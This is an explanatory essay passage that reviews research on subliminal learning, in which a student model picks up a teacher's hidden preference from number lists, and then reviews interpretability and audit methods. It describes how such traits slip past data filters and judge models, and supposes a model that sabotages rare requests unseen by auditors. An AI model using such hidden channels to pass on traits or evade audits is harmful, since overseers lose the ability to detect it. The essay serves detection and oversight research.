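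A list of numbers can carry information about the teacher because the prompt slightly changes how often the teacher writes each number. Suppose the original model would write 7 somewhere in a list 10% of the time, and the teacher 11%. Nobody could notice this in a single list, and it takes about 3,600 examples for the difference to reach twice its standard error. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. It attributes this to the student having to infer the cause of noisy outputs, with errors that are almost invisible at any one training step coming to dominate the final result.

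### Why would numbers change an answer about animals?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect usually requires a teacher and student that started as the same model. They illustrated this with a small network that has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher using only the digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same random starting parameters to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified digits well above chance, although it had never trained on them.

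Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the mathematics. Let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's parameters, and J the matrix that gives the rate at which each extra output responds to each parameter. If the changes are small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. When the student takes its first step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction

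d ≈ E[ JᵀJ ] Δ, so that Δ · d ≈ E[ ‖JΔ‖² ] ≥ 0

Because an average of squares cannot be negative, the student's first step moves it towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever inputs it trains on. This holds only if both networks share the same J. When Madl gave the student a different random start, its digit accuracy stayed at chance.

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed a cause specific to language models. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but activations of only a few thousand numbers, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap, as in superposition. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises the probability of some unrelated number tokens, such as "087". The teacher writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them also becomes more likely to say "owl". Zur and colleagues found that just putting "087" in a prompt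 can make a model favour owls.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed these entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still transferred. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect mostly disappeared.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, objected that this shows where the signal is but not how it turns into a liking for an animal. They propose that the prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. They computed it as

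v = average over x of [ h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where x is a request for numbers and h the resulting activation. Three tests support the idea.

- They kept the cat prompt but removed v from the teacher's activations. The number lists then had almost no effect on the student.
- They dropped the prompt and added v instead. The lists passed on the preference.
- Training shifted the student's own activations in a direction close to v. When they undid the shift along that direction, the student lost more than half of its preference.

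The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added the vector for each of 16 animals to the original model. The more effectively a vector made the model name its animal, the more strongly students acquired that preference from numbers (a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

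When teachers were steered with random vectors, their students learned those vectors too. The students became better at predicting the steered teacher's outputs but showed no trait that anyone could name.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the link between animal and numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If the signal depended on such associations, random noise in the model's parameters should weaken it. If it depends on accidental quirks of the parameters, noise should add more quirks for the student to pick up. When they added noise to a model and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama 3.1. The result favours the explanation based on accidental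 quirks, although Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test and say that it doesn't prove noise drives the effect in an unaltered model.

Hadley and Gultepe's other results conflict with the steering account. Students of steered teachers learned the teacher's vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference while their activations hardly moved along the vector for the animal. This may be partly because Hadley and Gultepe derived their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the cat prompt. But they also tried to learn a vector directly from the prompted teachers' lists, and it failed to pass on the preference. The two research groups mostly used different models, and nobody has settled which result is typical.

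Some of the other explanations fit together. Shared starting weights explain why the student can pick up the signal, and divergence tokens are where it appears in the data. In some of Madl's experiments, steering and entanglement were two descriptions of the same change. A single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose, and the tokens whose scores it raised were those entangled with the target.

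### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues think that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each large table of parameters W₀ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here α sets the size of the correction, and B and A are thin tables whose shared dimension r is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 64,000.

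They also varied the system prompt. During training, the student normally receives Qwen's default prompt, which tells it that it is Qwen. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt in training | Prompt at test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
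| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference for wolves rose to as much as 50.4% when the Qwen prompt was used in both training and testing, and to 97.9% when the ChatGPT prompt was used in both. When students trained with the Qwen prompt were tested without a system prompt, the preference stayed near 13%. The lists may not have caused even this small rise, because students trained with the ChatGPT prompt also named wolves 11% to 13% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't always produce a preference, since cat students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named cats less than 2% of the time.

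The researchers then switched the adapter on and off at particular words. They recovered most of the effect with the adapter active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little with it active everywhere else. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the adapter being active at the markers that separate chat turns, and it disappeared when the researchers trained without those markers.

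The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues chose the most effective learning rate for each rank, excluding rates that made the student incoherent. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 lists, a student of rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time.

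They think low rank matters because it limits how the student can change, and other limits had the same effect. A student of rank 256 barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but acquired it strongly when they penalised large changes to its parameters. More distinct lists also helped, but repeating a small set did not. Full fine-tuning can also pass on the preference, but it needs orders of magnitude more data than training at rank 2. They hypothesise that a constrained student learns a simple solution, and that learning one broad shift towards cats is simpler than learning each change in the numbers separately.

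Results also vary between models and set-ups. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested prompted teachers in four models and found meaningful transfer in only one. Transfer failed when the trait was a whole statement, such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1, but when Hadley and Gultepe trained student models on the output of prompted Llama teachers, the students named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists as Nief and colleagues and searched for good training settings.

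### Three routes for a hidden trait

Madl finds that a developer's ability to detect such a transfer before training the student depends on the route the trait takes through the network.

In the small digit network, the trait travels through parameters that teacher and student share at the start. Madl's check, called coverage, compares the student's first training step d with the teacher's change Δ:

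coverage = ( d · Δ ) / ( ‖d‖ ‖Δ‖ )

Coverage is 1 if the step points the way the teacher moved and 0 if the two are unrelated. Madl computed it for 54 kinds of random noise before training any student on them. Its rank correlation with the students' later accuracy on digits was about 0.95. Madl had expected very fine-grained noise to pass on little, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 0.815, and the student reached 0.825.

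In pretrained language models, a student can instead pick up a trait through words related to it. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour one target word, such as "seven", then trained a student on random text to match the teacher's probabilities for every word except the target. The student's probability of "seven" still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5. Training had raised the probabilities of "eight", "nine" and "six", whose directions overlap with that of "seven", and this raised the probability of "seven" too. When Madl also left the 100 most closely overlapping words out of the training loss, the probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 random words of similar frequency made no difference.

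The same thing happened with company names. Madl removed each of ten brand names from the loss, and the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level. So deleting a name from the training targets may not remove the preference for it.

Coverage doesn't predict whether a trait transfers by this route. When Madl used a student from a separate pretraining run, coverage fell to a quarter, but the trait transferred just as well. The student doesn't need the teacher's starting weights because separately trained models learn similar overlaps between related words.

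Traits that involve a rule, such as agreeing with a user's false claims, are passed on mainly through the body of the network, meaning all its parameters except the final table that turns activations into word scores. When Madl removed words like "yes" and "wrong" from the loss, students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree. Removing related words as well lowered the figure only to 59%. But the training prompts still contained users' claims, so the result doesn't show that a rule can pass through unrelated data.

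### Do the findings conflict?

Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning, but Madl found a great deal when training whole networks. The two experiments trained their student models on different data.

| Study | What the student learned from | Result of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | 10,000 number lists | No effect |
| Feng and colleagues | 25,800 number lists | 3% name cats; transfer needs far more data |
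| Amjith and colleagues (described below) | 100,000 number lists | Students lead an image generator to draw more cats |
| Madl | Teacher's word probabilities on random text, without the target word | Target's probability rises to about 0.5 |

Madl's students saw the probabilities of thousands of words, including close relatives of the target, while students in the number experiments saw only the digits that the teacher wrote. Access to the full probabilities did not explain Madl's strong effect, since a student that saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 for one that saw everything. The related words seem to matter more. In another test, Madl gave the teacher a favourite digit and trained students on number lists with that digit left out of the loss. The digit's probability rose only from 0.00015 to 0.017.

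So the two sets of results are compatible. Number lists carry a weak signal, which a student picks up easily only under constrained training, while a vocabulary full of related words carries a strong one. The word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title is too strong, because the effect also appears under full fine-tuning when there are enough lists. But the effect does depend on the prompt, as they found, so a test with one system prompt can miss a preference that appears with another. Madl's finding about brand names is a warning about deleting words, but it is weaker evidence on whether data with no related words can pass on a trait.

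### From numbers to pictures

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether a preference learned from numbers affects how a model handles images. They used Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images, and trained each student on 100,000 number lists.

They first showed the students pictures of scenes, clouds and other animals. On average, the students' activations had moved about 5% of the way towards those that the original model produces for the teacher's favourite animal or colour. They then used a student as the part of an image generator that reads the request. When asked for "My favorite cute creature.", the generator drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Students that had learned a colour or an art style had almost no effect on the generated pictures.

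The researchers attribute the difference to how the student changes. Much of the change is the same shift applied to every word. A small shift on every word of a request can change which animal appears, but the colour of a dress depends mostly on the word "dress", where the shift is too weak to change the colour.

They also trained students on number lists from a teacher that was told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love 39% of the time, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The students had picked up the topic of cats but not the teacher's feeling about them. For the colour crimson, the feeling did make a difference. Students of the teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with only 3% for students of the teacher that hated it.

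Amjith and colleagues' fully fine-tuned students raised the generator's share of cats by 21.4 points on one request, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students. Only two students were fully fine-tuned, but the result is evidence that the effect does not need LoRA.

### Which checks can find the trait?

Language models did not identify the animal from the lists, either when Cloud and colleagues asked another model to judge the data or when they put hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's prompt. Hadley and Gultepe fed the lists to the original model and found no trace of the animal in its activations.

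Hadley and Gultepe did find a trace in the gradients, the directions in which training on the lists would push the model. For steered teachers, these directions lined up with the right animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. They found no trace for prompted teachers. The method also needs a list of candidate vectors, and they say they would probably not have recognised the signal without one.

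Checks on the finished student work better, at least for simple traits. Madl compared the student's word probabilities with those of students trained without any trait, and flagged the word whose probability had risen most. This scan separated affected from unaffected students almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99) and reliably identified the right word. Madl could then remove the preference by editing the student so that the word's direction no longer overlapped with those of neighbouring words. The same scan also flagged students that had learned to agree with false claims, but there was no single word to remove, and editing the flagged words had no effect.

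Amjith and colleagues examined the student's parameters directly, with a method they call a weight lens. It takes the change ΔW that training made to each of the relevant tables of parameters, and scores every candidate word w by how much of the change lies along that word's direction τ:

s(w) = Σ ‖ τ(w)ᵀ ΔW ‖²

The lens ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For cat students the top word was "kitten". The lens worked even for colours, which never appeared in the generated pictures. It did worse when the teacher's trait was hatred of something, and the top words for those students were negative ones such as "coward".

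All of these successes involve traits with familiar names. A weight lens can only return words on its list, so it would return nothing useful for a student that had learned one of Blank and colleagues' random vectors.

### Does the comparison with images hold?

Subliminal learning resembles the relabelled-picture experiments because in both, a new model learns something real that people can't see in the data. But non-robust features are properties of the pictures and their labels, and networks of five different designs could all learn from the same altered set.

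Number lists mostly lack this independence from any one model. Blank and colleagues found that vectors extracted from one model helped that model predict its own number lists much more reliably than another model's. In one direction, the vectors made the other model's lists harder to predict. Feng and colleagues passed a preference between different base models, but the effect was weak. The lists also have no correct continuation, so their features predict only what one particular teacher would write and cannot be useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined.

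Nakkiran's filtered attack is a closer parallel. It worked on only one classifier, and a new classifier trained on its pictures learned almost nothing. A classifier with the same starting parameters as the attacked network might learn more from those pictures, as the students in the digit experiment did.

Some hidden signals in text pass easily between separately trained models, but people can often read them. Madl's brand names and numbers passed between models through related words. Feng and colleagues also studied a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher that favors something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. A filter then removes every answer that refers to the favored subject. The preference can still reach students built from other models, but later investigators found that the filtered answers kept faint traces of it, which people and language models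 could often identify by reading the answers.

In images, a pattern can be invisible to people and shared by most classifiers of the same kind. These experiments give little evidence of such patterns in text, where signals that nobody can read work mainly between copies of one model. That limit does not protect developers who train a model on text written by another version of the same model.

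## How much of what a language model computes fits human concepts?

Hidden signals in training data show what one model can pass to another, but not how much of a model's ordinary computation people could follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses three sets to make that question precise. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes.

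- C_M contains the concepts a model computes with.
- C_H contains the concepts a person understands.
- C_A contains the alien concepts, the members of C_M that people could not understand however well someone explained them.

A machine concept can be missing from C_H without being alien. AlphaZero's chess ideas were probably like this, if the grandmasters did learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could understand all (in its strong form) or most (in its weak form) of what is important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. They offer no argument that either form is true, and they restrict the principle to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

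They compare the principle to a result in computer science, that any Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) can simulate any other. One weakness of this comparison is that a person with enough paper could already simulate a language model by doing its multiplications one at a time, and would understand nothing about why it gave its answer. The principle therefore has to mean more than simulation, and nobody has yet said exactly what.

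The word "most" in the weak form also needs care. If a model behaves normally on 99,999 requests out of 100,000 and sabotages the other one, an account that misses the sabotage could still cover 99.999% of the model's behaviour.

### Why the overlap might be large

Language models learn from text that people wrote using human categories. A model can better predict the next word of a court judgment if it tracks who is suing whom. Photographs, by contrast, contain fine detail that nobody put there to communicate anything. So there is some reason to expect fewer unfamiliar features in language models than in image classifiers.

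A more general argument comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean summarising whatever information about one part of the world matters far away from it. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but its temperature, volume and pressure are nearly all that anyone across the room needs to know. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true, or science could not work as it does.

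*Abstractions are not Natural* tests the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Two identical systems have the same goals and explore the same world, but one sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first develops a concept of blue. This probably would not count against the hypothesis, because the second system never received the relevant information. But the hypothesis then predicts agreement only between learners with similar observations, and a language model's observations are unlike ours. It has no senses beyond its input, and it processes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Agreement between two language models is also not strong evidence that their shared concepts are natural, because they have usually trained on much the same text.

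### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite premise, that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect differences even where a familiar word seems to fit. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label such as sentiment_M, with M for machine, to remind researchers that what the unit tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways they have not yet found.

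Some researchers argue that the gap between what models compute and human concepts will not close by itself as models improve, because a system better than people at something will have concepts that people lack. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move in 2016 that surprised experts. This is plausible for Go, but greater skill does not always require new concepts, since a program can beat people by applying familiar ideas faster and more consistently.

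Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but answer that life without the word "house" would be clumsy, and that nobody could build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from it. A concept that lacks a short name but that someone can describe at length is not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

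Hewitt and colleagues named concepts by adding new words to a model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents each word. One word stood for a human notion of response length and another for diversity. In ordinary English prompts, the first produced answers of the requested length and the second produced more varied answers. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and it helped the researchers see what kinds of answer the model rated highly.

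Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord and others then asked models what their new words meant, in work summarised in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. They trained a new word in Google's Gemma-3-4B on very short, one-sentence answers and asked the model for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which looked like a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe cut the recipe to a few words. An explicit request for a single sentence did not make the model as terse. "Lack" also worked to some extent on the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

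They use the same check, called plug-in evaluation, for longer descriptions. They replace a word in a prompt with the model's description of it and see whether the behaviour returns. They do not yet know when models can describe what they have learned, and suspect that it may be harder when the concept depends less on particular words.

The "lack" result shows that a model may connect a familiar concept to a word that no person would try. The concept was terseness, which the researchers had chosen in advance and which anyone can recognise in the answers. The result leaves open whether models have concepts that people could not recognise at all.

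### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

To measure the overlap, researchers need a list of the features a model uses. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the model. Given an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU( W·h + b ) and then ĥ = D·z + c

where z has many more entries than h. Each column of D is a direction, and ĥ is a sum of those directions in the amounts given by z. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower

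‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ z

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries of z at once, so most end up at zero. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one feature of the text.

The penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds. In the two-dimensional example with arrows for fur, wheels and feathers, a picture with fur and wheels has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild it from the fur and wheels entries at strength 1 each, with a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for an entry along (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder can use that entry alone, with a penalty of λ. Training will then favour a "fur with wheels" entry although the network stores fur and wheels separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and add together linearly.

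Dictionaries of features reconstruct a model's activations only partly. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million entries, and reported that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part that reconstructions miss also helps a model predict text. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

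Much of what the dictionary leaves out may be ordinary human concepts too rare to get an entry. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic itself believed the 34 million entries were orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but did not say precisely what a complete set would be.

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model computes entirely with directions in its activations, and that each direction stands for one thing people can recognise. If it were true, building larger dictionaries would eventually solve the problem. But the second claim could be false even if the first were true. For example, a model working through a repeated procedure might have a direction that counts the remaining steps. That direction would have a precise function, but someone who looked only at the text would find no pattern, because nothing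 in the text would correspond to it.

### When the labels are wrong

Nobody can inspect millions of entries by hand, so researchers have a language model label them. It receives passages in which an entry was active and writes a short description of the entry. A model then uses the description to predict where the entry will be active in other passages. The entry's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

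Ronge and colleagues tested labels made in this way for Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, using published dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers. Some labels worked well. For example, an entry labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other labels did not match the researchers' findings.

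| Label | What the entry responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Words containing "coff", including "coffin" |
| "Morocco" and related concepts | Words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", even in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Text after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
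| Climate change and its impacts | Over 96% of all tokens |

Suppressing the first entry made the model use words like "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, so the problem was the label, not the test.

Ronge and colleagues tested five entries in a single layer that all had labels about coffee. For each entry, they picked ten terms that fitted its label better than the other four labels. The matching entry responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe a similar problem in Transformer Circuits Thread with ten groups of features. Each group had three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, but only one per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed.

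Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so their results do not give an error rate. The errors are also easy to misinterpret. The "coff" entry has nothing to do with the concept of coffee, but a person understands it once someone points out the pattern. The climate change entry is more worrying because its label sounds meaningful but nobody knows what the entry does.

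### Does each neuron have one job?

Another approach is to study the model's own neurons instead of the dictionary. A neuron in a language model computes one number from the activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the activation. Anthropic (2023) had set neurons aside because many responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed this to superposition.

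Opinion shifted in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder entries do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. It treated each neuron as two "poles", one for its positive values and one for its negative values. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

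Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether this neuron detects one concept or two is a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on such judgements and on how many weak responses the auditor counts, such as those of a Titanic neuron to other voyages and to steam engines.

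In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoided part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 raises the probability of "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both. The automatic description of the neuron doesn't mention "John".

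*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire in November, tests how well short descriptions predict the activity of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy. A description that said "coffee" would pass it for the "coff" entry, because random text rarely mentions coffins. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired.

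Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

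If 2% to 4% of those 286,000 neurons were as obscure as the ones in Cammarata's audit, each token would depend on roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons that nobody understands. This is only a rough estimate, because the neuron count and the percentages come from different models. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate, but planned to.

### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a person might not be able to explain what the model does. Suppose 90% of neurons are readable and the unreadable ones are scattered at random. Then about 35% of behaviours that depend on ten neurons would involve only readable ones, and almost none that depend on a hundred would. This calculation is pessimistic, since real behaviours may not need every neuron they use, but it shows how most neurons can be readable while few behaviours can be fully explained.

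The connections between features are a separate problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that when features share a limited number of dimensions, some connections between them are by-products of the crowding, like the interference between fur and wheels. Two readable features that never occur together can have a strong connection that looks like part of a mechanism but does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to study such connections because researchers had not yet identified specific ones in a trained language model.

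A model may also follow a rule that none of its parts contains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told of a chess-program designer who criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The criticism was accurate and useful for beating the program, but the rule appeared nowhere in its code and emerged from many other steps. Likewise, a hiring model could add up many nameable details of a résumé, as the X-ray networks may have added up nameable cues. An audit would then find a familiar meaning for every neuron, although the sum would be unfamiliar.

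Anthropic's interpretability team now spends less effort on breaking models into readable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team shifted towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write out. Lindsey gives the urgency of that work as a main reason, so the shift does not imply that decomposition will fail in the long run.

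### Features without a name

The labeling method also biases the measurements towards familiar concepts. A language model writes each label in existing words, and the label scores well if those words predict the entry's activity. An entry for something people have never named can only get a poor score or the label of the nearest familiar thing. Newer methods that describe whole activations in sentences, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also use existing words.

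Labels tend to describe a feature's strongest responses, where its meaning is usually clearest. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they could describe it and the more the model depends on it. Focusing on strong responses is therefore reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but it would miss a signal spread across thousands of weak responses, like the one carried by the 100 weak numbers in the worked example.

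Because of this tilt, the 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata could not explain can't be used to estimate how many concepts are alien. Some of those poles may respond to ordinary things that the tools failed to spot, and some may do nothing coherent. Among the 90%, a familiar label may cover a category that matches the human one on common text but differs from it elsewhere. A researcher would have to test the label on unusual cases to detect this, as Ronge and colleagues did when they tried "coffin" on an entry labelled coffee.

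## What does an audit that searches for familiar concepts miss?

Suppose again that a hiring model ranks candidates by a pattern in their wording that nobody has noticed, and that an auditor checks whether the model relies on race, sex or age. The argument that such an audit can mislead has four steps.

1. The model's behaviour depends on some feature.
2. The auditor tests whether the model relies on any concept from a list.
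3. The feature is not on the list.
4. So a clean result does not show that the behaviour is absent.

The conclusion follows only if the auditor has no other way to find the behaviour. The auditor often does, because the feature may correlate with a listed concept or the behaviour may be visible in the model's outputs.

Suppose the regularity is more common in women's résumés. An auditor who compares the model's scores for real male and female applicants can then find a gap without knowing what causes it. If the scores simply follow the feature, and the feature has a correlation of r with sex, the scores have the same correlation with sex. The standard error of a small correlation measured on n applicants is about 1/√n, so r reaches twice its standard error when

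n ≈ 4 / r²

The auditor needs about 100 applicants if r is 0.2 and about 10,000 if r is 0.02. If r is zero, no number is enough. The test with two résumés that differ only in the name would miss this feature even if r were large. Comparing real applicants can therefore catch features that the paired test misses, but the auditor has to work out whether the gap has an innocent explanation, such as a difference in experience.

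An auditor can also notice harmful outputs without knowing their cause, if the tests trigger the behaviour and someone recognises it as bad. If a model does something harmful on one request in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including a case. The hiring model's harm is difficult to recognise because each ranking may look reasonable by itself.

The argument therefore holds for features that are unrelated to every listed concept and whose effects are rare or hard to recognise. A longer list would help if the auditors had overlooked a concept, but not if nobody has the concept. Most audit experiments test only the first case, because researchers who plant a hidden behaviour have to know what it is.

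### Planted cues in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in image classifiers and tested whether common explanation methods revealed them. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of children's hands from the pre-puberty class. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes and measured how often it switched to the class paired with that cue. They compared classifiers that switched more than 85% of the time with normal ones that switched less than 10%.

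Researchers tested heat maps of influential pixels, rankings of influential training pictures, and a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answer depends on concepts the user defines.

When the researchers gave the methods X-rays with the tag, the heat maps mostly highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heat maps from normal classifiers, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. No heat-map method reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

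The researchers then removed the tagged pictures to simulate a user who did not know about the tag. For three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from the tainted and normal classifiers were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). But a user who has only the tainted classifier can't make this comparison, and a difference on untagged pictures doesn't reveal a tag.

The TCAV experiments come closest to directly testing the argument against concept lists. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the list, but it missed the blur even when that was included. When the list contained only ordinary clinical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish TCAV's results for the tainted classifier from its results for the normal one.

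Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median rating for classifiers that did rely on such cues.

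| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The other groups that saw an explanation gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for groups that saw none. The explanations may have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

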